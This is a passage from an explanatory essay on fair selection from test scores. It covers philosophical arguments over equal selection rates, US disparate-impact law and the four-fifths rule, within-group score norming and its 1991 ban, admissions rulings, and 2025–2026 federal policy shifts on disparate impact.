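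Beigang argues that equal selection rates make sense only as a rule for allocation, because they ignore how people actually perform and so cannot reveal whether a prediction is biased. The objection that equal rates would forbid a perfect predictor does not apply, because the rule covers what an institution does with predictions, however accurate they are. Like Walzer, Beigang thinks the right rule depends on the good being allocated, so equal rates may suit university places but not criminal punishment.

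Hedden's argument therefore gives little reason to reject proportional representation, though it does show that a test can select groups at different rates without being biased. He lists different thresholds for different groups among the possible responses to social injustice, but says that using them might itself be unfair. He compares the choice to charging drivers for entering a city at rush hour, which burdens poorer people. The city could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a college could keep its predictions accurate and pursue a fairer distribution by other means.

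Suppose that in the coin example, a college admits everyone the program predicts will get heads, so it admits 12 people from room A and 10 from room B. To admit 11 from each, it would have to reject someone with a .75 coin and admit someone with a .4 coin. Nobody has a good reason to want that exchange, so fairness does not require equal selection rates between arbitrary groups.

Supporters of quotas argue only for groups with a political claim. If room B stood for a community that the state had kept out of its colleges for generations, its members could demand the eleventh place without disputing any of the predictions. Anyone arguing against their claim would have to address what the state owes them and whether the person with the .75 coin should lose a place as a result.

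## How American law has chosen

Because rejected applicants can sue, employers and colleges need a standard of fair selection before philosophers agree on who has a claim to a place. Since 1964, American courts, agencies and legislators have had to choose among such standards, usually without naming the criteria, and they have changed their choice several times.

### Treatment and impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a practice to everyone that excludes one group at a higher rate and that the employer cannot justify. The ban on disparate treatment resembles qualified individualism. The disparate impact rule starts by comparing groups' selection rates, as proportional standards do, but an employer can justify a gap.

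The text of Title VII mostly fits the individualist standard. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of the 1989 report by a National Research Council committee, quotes a clause that does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in their workforce. Two senators who supported the use of tests said that an employer could set qualifications "as high as he likes". But in 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that Title VII created, decided that discrimination also included practices with an adverse impact on a protected group.

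The Supreme Court unanimously took the same view in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept its black employees in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina plant. It required a high school diploma for better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two aptitude tests. In 1960, 34 percent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its black men. White employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well. The Court held that good intentions did not excuse the company, which had to show that its requirements were related to the work.

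The Constitution sets a different standard. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), black applicants to the District of Columbia police had failed a test much more often than white applicants. The Court held that using the test violated the Constitution only if the police had a discriminatory purpose. The same failure rates could therefore support a claim under Title VII, but they could not prove a constitutional violation by themselves.

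### The four-fifths rule

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which took effect that September. Under their four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the 500 people in the pool were applying for 100 jobs, the criteria would give these results:

| Criterion | Minority selection rate | Majority selection rate | Ratio | Passes? |
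|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression criterion | 4.5% | 23.9% | .19 | No |
| Constant ratio criterion | 13.4% | 21.7% | .62 | No |
| Cole's criterion | 16.4% | 20.9% | .78 | No |
| Equal selection rates | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | Yes |

Equal selection rates is the only standard that passes, though the employer could pass without making the rates fully equal. To pass, it needs to hire 17 minority applicants, one more than under Cole's criterion.

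A test that fails the four-fifths rule can still be legal. The employer can defend it with a validation study showing that scores predict performance, and a correlation of .5 would be good evidence. An employer could therefore follow the regression criterion, fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin and still win its case.

However, the agencies also let employers skip validation if they eliminated the adverse impact. A Justice Department representative told the committee that a validation study could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that many employers had quietly arranged their numbers to avoid a lawsuit. Equal rates could therefore be the cheapest option, even though the rule did not require them.

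The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If it hired everyone in the pool who scored above −2, it would take 97.7 percent of the majority and 84.1 percent of the minority, for a ratio of .86, and pass. Minority applicants would still be about seven times as likely as majority applicants to be rejected, and the gap in test scores would be unchanged.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether a proportional final result was enough. Connecticut used a written test as the first stage in choosing welfare department supervisors. Of 48 black candidates, 26 passed (54 percent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 percent). From those who passed, the state promoted 11 black and 35 white candidates, or 23 percent of the original black candidates and 14 percent of the original white candidates.

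The state argued that a process that ended by favoring black candidates could not have discriminated against them. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so promoting other black employees did nothing for Winnie Teal, who had failed the test. The dissenters found this inconsistent. They thought that if the plaintiffs could use their group's pass rate to make their case, the state should be able to answer with the group's promotion rate. The majority's position makes sense if a gap between groups is evidence of an unfair barrier and the wrong is done to the individuals whom the barrier stops. That position rules out the view that only a group's share matters.

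### Percentiles within racial groups

The largest official experiment with equal selection rates began in 1981. State employment offices, which send job seekers to employers, used a federal test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. The U.S. Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, encouraged them to rank applicants by score. Because black and Hispanic applicants averaged much lower scores than white applicants, the Service had the offices convert each score into a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic, or everyone else.

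In a 1991 example from the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*, a raw score of 300 for a group of jobs that included accountants and nurses put a black applicant at the 87th percentile, a Latino applicant at the 74th and a white applicant at the 47th. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999) reprints a notice in which the department explained that the scoring was designed so that offices sending employers the people with the highest percentiles would refer each group roughly in proportion to its share of the applicants.

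Few applicants understood the system. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a critical magazine report, describes a Virginia man named Holman who took the test in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant that he had done better than 49 percent of test takers nationwide, but the comparison was only with his own group. The National Research Council committee supported adjusting scores but called this kind of reporting "deceptive".

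In 1986 William Bradford Reynolds, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the Employment Service that the practice was illegal. He argued that the government could give preference by race only as a last resort, to remedy serious discrimination by a particular employer. Delahunty (1988), in *Perspectives on within-group scoring*, set out the department's constitutional and statutory objections. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that courts had already approved score adjustments, including 250 extra points for each minority candidate on a New York promotion exam. The Labor Department agreed not to expand the system until the National Research Council had studied it.

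The committee attributed the dispute to conflicting values. Opponents of preferences appealed to equality under the law, individualism and merit. Supporters pointed to slavery and segregation and argued that competition is not fair until people have comparable chances in life. Two heads of the same civil rights division also disagreed. Reynolds thought that racial classifications were presumptively unconstitutional whatever their purpose. Burke Marshall, who had held the post in the 1960s, argued that discrimination works against a people, so a remedy cannot be limited to individuals who prove they were victims.

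### The case for able workers

The committee's recommendations are in another chapter of its report, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. It illustrated the problem with 136 carpenters who were already employed. Each took the test, their supervisors rated their work, and the committee divided both results at arbitrary cutoffs:

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
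|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at the job | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor at the job | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who passed the test, 13 percent of white carpenters and 38 percent of black carpenters were poor at the job. Among those who failed, half of the white carpenters and a quarter of the black carpenters were good at the job. By these figures, the test favored black carpenters. But the test would have screened out 15 percent of the good white carpenters and 50 percent of the good black carpenters. Data on the same 136 people therefore support both sides, depending on whether one compares people with the same test result or people who do the job equally well.

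The committee gave more weight to the good workers the test would reject. It stressed that these errors affect low scorers of every race and fall more heavily on black workers only because more of them score low. The committee judged it unfair for a test's weaknesses to fall hardest on groups "already burdened by the effects of past and present discrimination", which is a moral premise rather than an empirical finding.

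The committee also found that the test predicted performance too weakly to justify the exclusion. Its average correlation with supervisors' ratings was about .3. In one set of calculations, the committee assumed a more cautious correlation of .2, a gap of .9 standard deviations between the groups, and a referral rate of 20 percent for the majority. Ranking by raw score would then refer 4 percent of the minority, while ranking by within-group percentile would refer 20 percent. Using percentiles lowered the correlation between score and performance in the whole pool from .22 to .20. On less favorable assumptions, in which the test overpredicted black workers' performance, the correlation fell from .23 to .18. The committee thought such a loss was trivial for an employer choosing one applicant in three but could matter for one with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

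The committee considered a second adjustment that would depend on the quality of the test:

points added = (1 − r²) × difference in average scores

Here r is the correlation between score and performance. With a perfect test, where r is 1, the adjustment would add nothing. If r is .3, the adjustment closes 91 percent of the gap, so the results are almost the same as with within-group percentiles. In the pool of 500, it has the same effect as Darlington's third definition and gives the minority 15 places.

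The committee recommended keeping some form of score adjustment but giving employers and applicants more information. Each person would receive a percentile, with the comparison group named, and an estimate of their chance of doing above-average work. If test scores correlate .3 with job performance, someone at the 16th percentile of all test takers has a 38 percent chance and someone at the 84th has a 62 percent chance, so these estimates would discourage employers from making too much of a low score.

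The committee also proposed a compromise in which offices would refer everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted scores. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four people. Using raw scores, the office would refer three white applicants and one black applicant. Using adjusted scores, it would refer one white applicant and three black ones. Under the compromise, the employer sees all six people who appear on either list. Nobody loses a referral, but there are still only two jobs, so the government leaves the choice to the employer.

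### Gottfredson's criticism

In *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the psychologist Linda Gottfredson accused the committee of presenting a political preference as a scientific conclusion. The committee had called the burden of errors on minority workers "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores. Gottfredson replied that there was no technical reason to compare good workers rather than people with the same score. She also thought the remedy did not fit the complaint, which was about able people with low scores. Every black applicant would receive extra points, and those with the highest scores would benefit first.

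Her strongest evidence came from the committee's own data on carpenters. She estimated what would happen if black carpenters' scores were raised enough to give good workers of both races about the same chance of passing. The number of good black carpenters who passed would rise from 8 to 14, but the number of poor ones would rise from 5 to 17. More than half of the black carpenters hired would then do poorly, and employers might come to associate being black with poor work.

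Committee members published replies, but they had already answered some of these points in their report. They had written that psychometrics alone could not settle fair use of the test, and they openly gave their moral reason. They had designed their compromise so that no white applicant would lose a referral, although Gottfredson claimed they gave no weight to the interests of higher-scoring groups. An adjustment has to cover the whole group because nobody can tell in advance which low scorers are able. Gottfredson's carpenter example overstates how much an employer with a fixed number of jobs would lose, because she left the white cutoff unchanged and so hired 18 more people.

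Even so, only 6 of those 18 would be good at the job, compared with half of the white carpenters who had failed the test. The committee conceded that adjusting scores would lead to somewhat more hiring mistakes, but "somewhat" understates the increase for these carpenters. Both sides also relied on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. Gottfredson was right that the phrase "scientific grounds" was an overstatement. She proposed openly stating the value of each kind of result, as the utility models do. The committee would then have had to defend its priorities, but this would not have shown that they were wrong.

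### The ban of 1991

By Gottfredson's account, the committee's idea of fairness helped end the practice. The idea entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that President George H. W. Bush vetoed in 1990. When the public learned of it, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already denying that they wanted quotas, accepted a ban. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 passed by 93 votes to 5 in the Senate and 381 to 38 in the House. Section 106 makes it illegal to adjust scores on employment tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

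The Labor Department ended within-group scoring at once. It had received 1,523 comments on its plans for the test the year before, but explained that the Act required the change. It kept the test and, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* reported, paid for research to improve it. The correlations were the same in December 1991 as in October. Congress had decided what employment offices must do, but its vote could not show whether the able workers they turned away had a fair complaint.

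Besides excluding quotas, Section 106 stops employers from using the separate cutoffs that Thorndike's and Cole's criteria usually require, or a separate regression line for each race, even where it would predict better. In Cole's Case A, that means hiring 4 minority applicants instead of 20. For test scores, Congress had in effect chosen qualified individualism over both unqualified individualism and proportional shares.

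Yet the same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII. An employer could be sued over the gap that a test produced but could not close it by adjusting the scores, though it could still look for a different test. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court allowed a New York county to redesign its police exam to exclude fewer minority candidates, because every candidate took the same exam under the same rules.

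Discarding a test after the results are known is legally riskier. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A city may consider racial results when it designs a test, but it has much less freedom to do so once particular people have passed.

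### Colleges and open numbers

The law treated college admissions differently, because section 106 covers only employment. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's practice of reserving 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants, but allowed colleges to consider race as one factor among many. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), it struck down the University of Michigan's automatic 20-point bonus for minority applicants, which resembled the bonus that Darlington had proposed. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it approved the less explicit use of race by the university's law school. Darlington and Petersen had wanted colleges to state their preferences as numbers, but the law gave colleges a reason not to do so for the next twenty years.

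*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended most of the freedom colleges still had to consider race in admissions. The Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage because of their race. Colleges may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected her life, if it bears on her character or on what she can contribute. A college choosing among the pool's 500 applicants could no longer use any of the separate cutoffs discussed here, whether for proportional shares, equal chances or better predictions.

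### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed she had lost a promotion and then her job to gay colleagues. Her regional appeals court required extra evidence from members of majority groups. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, and according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, all plaintiffs in disparate treatment cases now face the same standard of evidence. The decision did not concern disparate impact, but it made preferences riskier for employers, since a majority applicant who loses a job because of one can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

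On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to stop enforcing disparate impact liability as far as the law allowed. The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The claim exaggerates the formal rule, which lets employers justify their tests, but it is closer to the truth for a firm that cannot afford a validation study. Paretti reported in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that the EEOC would close nearly all complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, leaving applicants to sue on their own.

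In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under its Title VI rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later gave up disparate impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

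The most direct attack on the four-fifths approach came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. It says the person suing must prove that the practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The office described disparate impact as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

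The 1978 and 2026 policies protect different people from different mistakes. In 1978 federal agencies would have treated the pool's ratio of .19 as a reason for the employer to prove that its test worked. Under the 2026 opinion, the law presumes that the test is related to the job, and official concern about the same ratio counts as a source of pressure to hire by race.

The requirement that an alternative be equally effective calls for a similar judgment. Suppose a rejected applicant proposes the second test described earlier, which would give the minority 10 places instead of 4 but reduce the number of successful hires by slightly less than one in every 100 people hired. Even after a statistician estimates that loss, a judge has to decide whether it is small enough to ignore.

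Former leaders of the federal agencies dispute the opinion, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that the Supreme Court has long enforced the rules on both treatment and impact, and that the office relied on a separate opinion in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the office's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new statute. Individuals can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, according to Zheliabovskii (2026) in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

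The EEOC then withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action on June 30. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its rules on July 31. Also in July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Without these reports, the government would find it harder to notice a gap.

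As of December 2026, the EEOC's own withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines still appears to be pending. The National Law Review reported that the agency had planned to issue a final rule in November, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The withdrawal would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule, but only Congress or the courts can remove disparate impact from Title VII.

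### State and local rules

Some states and cities have moved the other way, especially on automated hiring. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's existing discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally.

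New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, the same calculation used in the four-fifths rule, and the employer must publish the results. The city set no minimum ratio. An employer that used such a tool to rank the pool by predicted performance would have to publish the ratio of .19, but the audit law would not require it to change whom it hired.
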